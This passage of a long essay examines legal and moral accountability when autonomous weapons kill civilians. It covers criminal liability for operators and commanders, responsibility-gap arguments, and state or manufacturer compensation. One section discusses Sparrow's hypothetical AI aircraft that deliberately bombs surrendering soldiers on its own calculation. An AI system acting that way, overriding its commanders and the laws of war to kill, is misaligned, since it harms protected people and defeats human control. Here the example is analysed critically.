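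Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor in Copenhagen who also advises the ICC's prosecutor, does not think the gap is unique to autonomous weapons. In a 2023 article that Bo quotes, he points out that a soldier commits no crime if a normally reliable cruise missile unexpectedly malfunctions, or if the soldier attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank". He thinks a gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers, and he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), he adds that a state should use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon complies with IHL at least as well as soldiers would.

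Bo replies that the existing gap is not inevitable. She cites the law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can blame somebody else. The analyst thinks the commander demanded a low casualty estimate, while the commander thinks the intelligence was sound. Bo fears that AI will add people and possible mistakes to this process.

Heller and Bo may also be measuring different things. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers kill 100 civilians by mistake and courts could convict someone for 20 of those deaths. Autonomous weapons doing the same job kill 40, and courts could convict someone for two. The number of deaths for which nobody can be convicted falls from 80 to 38, but their share of all civilian deaths rises from 80% to 95%. Heller's comparison is the better guide to whether civilians are safer. Bo's concern is still valid,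 because commanders have less reason to prevent mistakes if they expect almost none to lead to a conviction.

A simpler reply to Bo is that courts can already try people who deploy these weapons recklessly. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, notes that a human always chose to use the weapon and may be a better candidate for blame than the tool. It accepts that blaming that person can seem unfair when the machine acts unpredictably. The reply is largely right for countries whose law covers recklessness, and most soldiers who face trial will be tried in their own country. It is much weaker for the ICC, which is meant to act when national authorities will not. Bo also notes that even national courts have seen few criminal cases over how armed forces choose and attack their targets.

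### Watching and doing nothing

An operator may lawfully launch a munition over an empty road and then see it dive towards a lorry full of farm workers. The stop command works and there is time to use it, but the operator does nothing. The operator had no guilty mind at launch and forms one only when there is no further act to punish, because the definitions of the crimes refer to "directing" or "launching" an attack.

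Most national legal systems recognize commission by omission, which treats a person who had a legal duty to prevent a result, and failed to, like a person who caused it. Article 86 of AP I also requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to fulfil a duty to act. The Rome Statute has no equivalent clause because its drafters could not agree on one, and scholars disagree about whether it covers omissions even without one. Its crime of attacking civilians fits omission liability particularly poorly, because such liability normally concerns harmful results, such as deaths, while this crime is complete when the attack is launched.

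The operator must also have had a duty to act and the ability to carry it out. The duty most likely comes from Article 57(2)(b) of AP I, which requires people to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. A defence lawyer could argue that the article binds those who carry out an attack, not someone who only monitors a machine. That argument would be weak if monitoring was the operator's job and the army had provided a stop command for halting such attacks.

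The greater obstacle to conviction is that the operator may have been unable to stop the weapon. In *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), Bo concludes that, at least in some situations, courts can convict only people who were able to supervise the weapon, intervene and stop it. An operator who cannot stop it because jamming cuts the link, or because its dive leaves three seconds to react, commits no criminal omission. An army could therefore shield its operators from this kind of liability by buying weapons that nobody can stop. Bo wants a treaty to require human control. According to the Asser Institute, she also wants it to place duties on individuals and ensure that they can fulfil them.

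Guilt still depends on the mental element of the crime. An operator who recognised the workers and let the munition continue because a few deaths seemed acceptable may be as guilty as one who fired at them, but an operator who froze, or who believed the label on the screen, is not.

### The operator who followed orders

Operators usually launch on someone else's orders. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, an order excuses a person only if they were legally obliged to obey it and did not know it was unlawful, and if it was not manifestly unlawful. The Yugoslavia tribunal's statute was stricter and allowed judges to treat orders only as a reason for a lighter sentence.

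An operator told to search a valley for missile launchers will seldom need to rely on orders as a defence. If the order looked proper and the operator did not know about the lorries, the operator did not intend to attack civilians. It then matters more what the person who gave the order knew.

### The commander

A commander can be convicted for ordering the crime or, under command responsibility, for failing to prevent or punish it. Someone who orders an attack must have the same state of mind as an operator who launches one, but a commander often sees more of the risk. If ten operators each fly one hour-long search over the road, each accepts a 45% chance of hitting a civilian lorry. The commander who orders all ten searches knows that they will almost certainly hit at least one, because the combined chance is above 99%.

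When no operator intended an attack on civilians, the commander's practical certainty that one would happen is not enough to show that the commander intended it. Any general who fights a long war is practically certain that some soldier will shoot a civilian by mistake, and nobody considers that a war crime in itself. A court should ask what the commander knew about particular attacks and what could have reduced the danger. The case against the commander is much stronger if the ten searches could have been split into short flights over empty stretches of road and the commander didn't take the trouble.

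Command responsibility has a lower mental standard. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if they knew or "should have known" that their forces were committing or about to commit crimes. The Yugoslavia tribunal's statute used the phrase "had reason to know", which the judges took to require information that put the commander on notice. Ignorance is a weaker defence under the ICC standard, because commanders are also judged on what they would have learned by doing their job properly. Under Article 28, negligence is not enough to convict a civilian superior, such as a defence minister, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

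If operators deliberately send munitions over a village to punish its inhabitants, and their commander never reads the strike reports, the commander can be guilty without having known about the crime or wanted it, provided the other conditions of Article 28 are met.

The lower standard does not make commanders liable when the operators are innocent, because command responsibility still requires a crime by a subordinate, and an operator who honestly trusted the machine has not committed one. Buchan and Tsagourias, who would treat the weapon as a subordinate, suggest that commanders are negligent if they fail to install an available update that would make the weapon more accurate. Under existing law, that negligence leads to command responsibility only if a human subordinate also committed a crime.

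A colonel might approve a munition without reading the test report, which warns that it confuses a common type of lorry with a launcher. The colonel tells the operators that the munition is reliable. They believe this and use it, and it kills a lorry driver. The operators had no guilty mind, so they committed no crime for which the colonel could be held responsible as a superior. The colonel did not intend or foresee the death, and so is not directly liable under the Rome Statute or the tribunal's reading of AP I. The colonel could be prosecuted only under national law, perhaps for negligent killing or dereliction of duty.

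If the colonel read the report and approved the munition anyway, the tribunal's interpretation would allow a conviction for recklessness. Reading the report therefore increases the colonel's risk of conviction, which gives officers a reason not to read such reports. Some national systems weaken this incentive by treating people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. Armed forces can weaken it further by requiring officers to sign for the test results before they approve a weapon, since it is then difficult to claim ignorance.

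### Proving what someone knew

A criminal court must be sure beyond reasonable doubt of what the accused knew at a particular moment. Bo and colleagues report two opposing views of how autonomous weapons affect this. Some argue that complex code makes it harder to trace harm to anyone's intent. Others argue that the settings record the user's intent, because someone has to specify what the weapon attacks and under what conditions.

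The second view is more convincing for deliberate crimes. A log may show that the operator drew the search area around a market and loaded a target profile that matched buses, while a rifle leaves no such record. Britain told the UN expert group in 2018 that automatic recording might even improve accountability.

Logs are less useful for explaining why software made a mistake. With machine learning, investigators can often see the system's inputs and outputs but not how it reached its result. The prosecution has to prove what the operator foresaw, not why the software confused a lorry with a launcher, so this "black box" problem matters less for guilt than people often assume. It matters more when the defence claims that nobody could have predicted the fault, or when a charge under AP I requires proof that the accused caused a death.

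Investigators can sometimes test such claims by rerunning the same software on the recorded sensor data, but only if the army has kept the data and the exact version of the software. If the weapon went on learning after launch, its software might no longer have matched the version the operator knew. Some government representatives told Bo and colleagues that their states would never use such weapons.

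The weapon's manual can be more useful evidence than its code. If the legal review found the weapon lawful only when used away from civilian traffic, the manual should include that restriction, and an operator who ignored it will find it hard to deny knowing the risk. An operator who followed the manual has a good defence, and investigators should then look at the people who tested and approved the weapon.

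The armed forces whose members are under suspicion hold most of this evidence. The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches and to prosecute them or hand them over, whatever their nationality. But foreign and international investigators usually need the suspect's state to share its logs voluntarily, unless the UN Security Council has made a binding decision. Critics say internal inquiries favour military sources over civilian ones and miss patterns because they treat each incident separately.

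Bo and colleagues therefore stress administrative and safety investigations, which can examine faults in a weapon or procedure even when nobody is suspected of a crime. Investigators might find that three units had separately destroyed the same model of lorry. If the army circulates that finding, an operator or commander who later sends the munition over a road full of those lorries cannot plausibly claim ignorance.

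## Who answers when the operator had no real control?

An operator who could neither foresee a mistaken strike nor stop it has usually committed no crime, and the same may be true of everyone else involved. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Some think it makes autonomous weapons immoral, while others deny that it exists. Another worry is that the operator will be blamed anyway. The victims' families may care less about who is guilty than about getting an explanation and compensation.

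### A machine that nobody controls

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines whether the user or the manufacturer is responsible. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the user is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

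Machines that learn while they work do not fit this division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records what each type of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, the operator did not steer it there, and the programmer did not supply the experience that misled it, because the rover gathered that on Mars. A supervisor may not be able to help if the machine has better information or works too fast to follow. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

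The argument is strongest for weapons that keep learning after launch, which some governments have said they would never use. If an army trains and tests the software and then stops it from changing, users can know how often it fails, even though it may still be opaque. A commander who knows that a munition mistakes 2% of lorries for missile launchers knows enough to decide whether to launch it over a busy road. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee against errors, but the commander can make this decision without knowing which lorry the munition might hit.

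In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applies the problem to war and adds the moral premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that the dead and their relatives deserve at least this much respect. In his example, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

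Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- **The programmers** may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. The more it learns from experience, the less they can predict its choices, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- **The commander** accepted a risk, as an artillery officer does. But once the weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to punish the commander for choices the commander did not control.
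- **The machine** cannot be punished, because punishment requires suffering that people would take seriously. Destroying the machine would not be enough.

He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make choices that adults cannot fully control but are too young to be held responsible for them. Using the weapons would therefore be unfair either to their victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

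Sparrow accepts that the weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that sometimes go astray. The radar-hunting Harpy fits that description, so his argument does not count against every weapon that selects a target. He also sees a version of the problem when a human makes the final decision but relies on a computer to label aircraft as friend or foe. That case resembles the Minab strike, where some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence, more closely than his bomber example resembles any weapon known to be in service. The comparison with child soldiers also helps his critics, because courts can convict the adults who recruit children, whatever the children go on to do.

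### Someone chose to launch it

The most direct reply is that a person decided to use the weapon. Himmelreich (2019) makes this precise in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* by defining control. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not occur in those situations without that order.

The munition that searches a road for an hour has a 45% chance of attacking at least one civilian lorry. The commander can't control whether it hits a particular lorry at 9:40, because a small change in traffic could send it after another one or none. But by deciding whether to launch it, the commander controls whether drivers face the risk at all. Himmelreich argues that this control is enough to make the commander at least partly responsible. That may mean having to explain the decision and apologise, even if punishment would be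 unfair.

Wood (2024) also argues, in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, that at least one person will almost always be clearly responsible for deploying an autonomous weapon and for what follows. This answers Sparrow well when the commander had a real choice and knew the risk. Himmelreich limits his claim to commanders who had a choice and sets aside the question of what they knew. A commander given a false test report controls a risk without knowing its size, so the people who wrote or approved the report bear more responsibility.

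Another reply is to share responsibility among everyone who designed, bought, approved and used the weapon. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of this debate, points out that each person's responsibility does not shrink just because more people are involved. In some cases a group can be responsible even if it seems unfair to blame any single member. But Oimann objects that someone responsible for a bad design is not automatically responsible for the strike. This objection matters more if the aim is to identify who did the killing than if the family wants an explanation, which an engineer may be better able to give than the operator.

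Some deaths may simply be accidents. According to Oimann, *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) compares weapons to bridges. Society sets a standard of reliability, and engineers must meet it. If a bridge meets the standard but is destroyed by a storm too rare for the standard to cover, perhaps nobody is responsible for the deaths. On this view, someone is to blame if a weapon fails because it fell short of its standard or because people misused it, but perhaps nobody is if everyone took the required care.

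The comparison is helpful but leaves out who sets the standard. People who cross a bridge benefit from it and can usually vote for the government that regulates it. The lorry drivers under the munition don't benefit from it and have no say in whether a 2% error rate is acceptable. Calling their deaths accidents may be fair to the operator, but it does not show that the drivers should bear the risk.

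Somebody may still have had a duty even if nobody is to blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which discusses people working with robot swarms, distinguishes four gaps: nobody to blame, nobody able to explain the decision to others, no explanation from public institutions, and nobody with enough awareness, ability or motivation to prevent the harm. An army can reduce the last three without convicting anyone, by keeping records, publishing its investigations and assigning people to look for errors. The Pentagon could end much of the silence about Minab by publishing its report, whether or not anyone there committed a crime.

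A more drastic proposal is for someone to accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Oimann calls this "blank check" liability and attributes it to the philosophers Champagne and Tonkens. Victims would know whom to hold responsible, and a senior officer with the power to cancel the mission might sign only after asking hard questions. But a junior operator who has to sign before each shift would take the blame if the weapon goes wrong without gaining any influence over it.

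### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people come to blame a human who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

Her main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

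The operators made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters, and workers had followed instructions to cut corners when testing valves. The presidential commission recognised these wider problems and recommended better displays, yet it wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The crew of the USS Vincennes had a similar problem with their displays, which did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

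Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had reportedly been watching a television programme on her phone, so she bore some blame. Still, Uber had given her the dull task of monitoring a car that rarely required her to intervene, and it disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving.

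Blame can be shared. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites a study by Noh in which ordinary people distributed responsibility across networks of humans and AI. This suggests that the public can accept a more complicated account than "human error". The finding does not show that people assign responsibility to each party in proportion to its actual control, especially if the first news reports mention only the operator.

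### Does blaming the operator protect civilians?

The military case for personal accountability is that people take more care when they know they must answer for the result. Himmelreich quotes the US Army's rule that "commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". Under this rule, a commander cannot escape responsibility by blaming a subordinate or a computer. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, published by a US defence institute, also argues that the moral burden should stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force. He adds that refusing to use AI can be wrong if AI could reasonably have reduced civilian harm.

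Accountability can work without a criminal trial. Navies often relieve a captain of command after a collision, even if a junior officer was in charge of the ship at the time. This may be hard on the captain, but captains can train their officers, set the rules for the watch and order the ship to slow down, and the threat of losing command gives them a reason to do so.

Fear of punishment does much less for an operator with none of these powers. It may make the operator check the target profile twice, but it cannot restore a jammed radio link or add ten seconds to a weapon's dive. It may even discourage operators from reporting near misses, which the armed forces need to know about to find software faults. Operators who expect to take the blame could also refuse so many good targets that commanders stop asking for their approval.

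The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that punishing the operator can achieve little. Punishing the crew that shot down the British Tornado would not have corrected the software's criteria, or helped the crew that shot down an American jet ten days later understand automatic mode.

In the military cases, however, the crumple zone has mostly affected reputations, since the Pentagon cleared the crew of the Vincennes and no court convicted anyone over the Patriots. Because armed forces have an interest in protecting their people as well as their weapons, they are more likely to respond to a mistaken strike on foreign civilians by mentioning human error in general terms, without anyone suffering serious consequences.

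A duty on operators protects civilians when it forces the army to give operators what they need to fulfil it. If operators must stop unlawful attacks, the army has to provide a working stop command, time to use it and protection from a superior who resents the interruption. A duty that only requires operators to sign a form mainly protects the weapon's designers, its buyers and those who ordered its use.

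### Reparation from the state

The state is the obvious party to pay, since it is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces whoever was at fault. But it owes reparation only for a breach, and Bo and colleagues note that it can be hard to establish whether an unintended incident was a breach, or how failures by several people were connected.

Reisman (2013) also points out, in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, that the main treaty provisions make payment depend on a violation rather than on the injury, and do not direct the money to the injured person. A family usually needs its own government to make the claim, and that government may trade the claim away or keep the proceeds.

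Finding a court is often harder still. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda there in 1999 for harm during a war that began in 1998. Congo asked for more than $11 billion, and in 2022 the court ordered Uganda to pay $325 million. Iran sued the United States there over the downed airliner, relying partly on aviation treaties, and the two governments settled before the court ruled. It is hard to see which treaty would let Iran bring a similar case over the school in Minab.

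Victims who sue a foreign state in their own country's courts face state immunity, the rule that one state's courts generally cannot judge another state's official acts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing civil claims over Nazi war crimes, even though Germany admitted the crimes. Under the ruling, victims could not seek compensation from Germany through the Italian courts, though the ruling did not excuse Germany's conduct.

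A state has no such immunity in its own courts unless its own law grants it, but those courts have often rejected claims arising from combat. After the air strike near Kunduz, Germany voluntarily paid $5,000 to each of about 100 affected families. In 2016 its highest civil court ruled that the ordinary law on compensation for official misconduct did not cover military operations abroad. *Collateral Damages*, which compares Israeli and American practice, quotes an Israeli court that called a boy's death a terrible tragedy but found that this did not justify holding the state or its soldiers liable.

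Governments sometimes create a claims commission for a particular war. More than thirty states signed a convention in December 2025 to set one up for Ukraine. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) considers such commissions useful for the people they cover but warns that they tend to serve politically popular groups. A family harmed in a war that attracts less attention may have nowhere to bring a claim.

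### Makers, buyers and weapons review

A civil claim against the manufacturer could succeed without proof that anyone intended harm. Rethinking SLIC, a project on liability for serious violations of international law, explains that courts can hold companies liable for negligence, including through the acts of their employees. The claimant would typically have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. If engineers knew that a munition misidentified a common lorry as a launcher and did not tell the army, those facts would strongly support the claim.

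A claim against a weapon's maker might still fail in law. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies involved in making the Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because American law excludes claims arising from combat, and the judges extended that protection to the companies. Makers can also argue that the government approved the design or that the crew ignored instructions. These arguments have some merit, since a company does not choose where an army uses its munition, but they do not excuse a defect that the company concealed.

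Weapons review offers a way to trace responsibility to failures before the weapon was used. Article 36 of AP I requires the state to carry out this review, so failing to do so can be a breach even before the weapon harms anyone. Bo and colleagues conclude that a state can in theory be responsible for violations during development as well as use. If officials never tested the munition on civilian lorries, investigators can find a serious failure without knowing what the operator was thinking.

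A good review would record the error rates, where testers measured them, the conditions for safe use and which officials accepted the remaining risk. Buyers can demand the same information in the contract and make the company pay for defects it hid. But Article 36 does not tell states how to conduct a review or require them to publish the results. A victim's family would still have to connect a missing test to a particular death, using files the state can keep secret.

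### Paying without proving a crime

In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof observes that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or kill everyone in a village without any person acting intentionally or recklessly. She argues that the state should be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for such serious violations of IHL. Her proposed system is modelled on tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs. Criminal law suits conduct that society wants to eliminate, while tort law can regulate activities that are useful but dangerous. National courts developed tort law in the nineteenth century in response to industrial machinery, and Crootof expects autonomous weapons to prompt a similar development in international law.

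In a 2022 article also called *War Torts*, Crootof extended the idea to every kind of weapon and to lawful attacks that harm civilians. A state would then owe compensation for the harm to the lorry driver even if the commander had done everything right. Her 2023 article discusses the questions such a claim would raise, including how serious the harm must be, what caused it and which defences the state may use.

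*War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) makes a similar proposal based on an existing insurance model. Since the Second World War, American law has provided compensation for civilian contractors injured or killed by the hazards of war. The proposal would extend this protection to any civilian harmed by a state's military operations. Donilon and colleagues argue that this would give victims some support and make the true cost of a war visible.

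The size of the payment determines whether it would also make armed forces more careful. The hour-long search over the road produces an average of 0.6 wrong matches, compared with 0.025 for the shorter search of a smaller area. If each wrong match kills one person, then at $200,000 per death the expected cost is $120,000 for the long search and $5,000 for the short one, which gives the army a financial reason to prefer the short search. At $2,500 per death, the costs are $1,500 and about $63, and the difference is trivial next to the price of a munition.

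That lower figure comes from a 2005 American payment record from Afghanistan, quoted in *Collateral Damages*. The record lists the death of a wife as one unit at $2,500. Voluntary payments can reach a family quickly and spare it a trial, but the state decides whom to pay and how much, and it does not have to explain what went wrong. *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability* describes the American system as the most extensive, but its "combat exclusion" leaves out the kind of harm an autonomous weapon is most likely to cause.

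| Route | Who pays | What the claimant must show | What states or courts have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reparation for a breach | The state | A violation of an international obligation | Uganda had to pay Congo, 23 years after Congo sued |
| Claim against the maker | The company | Usually negligence that caused the harm | An American court rejected the Aegis claims |
| Failure to review the weapon | The state | An inadequate review and a link to the harm | No well-known award |
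| War torts, 2016 version | The state | A serious violation, without proof of fault | A proposal only |
| Compensation for all civilian harm | The state | That its military operation caused the harm | A proposal, based on cover for American contractors |
| Voluntary payment | The state, if it wishes | Whatever the state asks for | Payments in Afghanistan, often small |

Paying for lawful harm carries two risks, though neither is a good reason to leave injured families uncompensated. A rich state might treat compensation as the price of killing civilians, which is a reason to keep criminal trials and investigations alongside payments. An armed group that owes nothing under the scheme might put more civilians near its weapons to raise its enemy's costs, but armed groups already have an incentive to do this because they can gain politically from civilian deaths.

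The harder problem is persuading states to bind themselves. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) notes that IHL binds states but has no binding forum, and that the states that use force most often have the least reason to create one. National parliaments could act sooner. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes a process for notifying legislatures about autonomous systems, and points out that democracies already have oversight bodies that receive secret military information. Such a body could compare the weapons review with the strike records and request payments for the victims, even when no foreign court can hear their claim.
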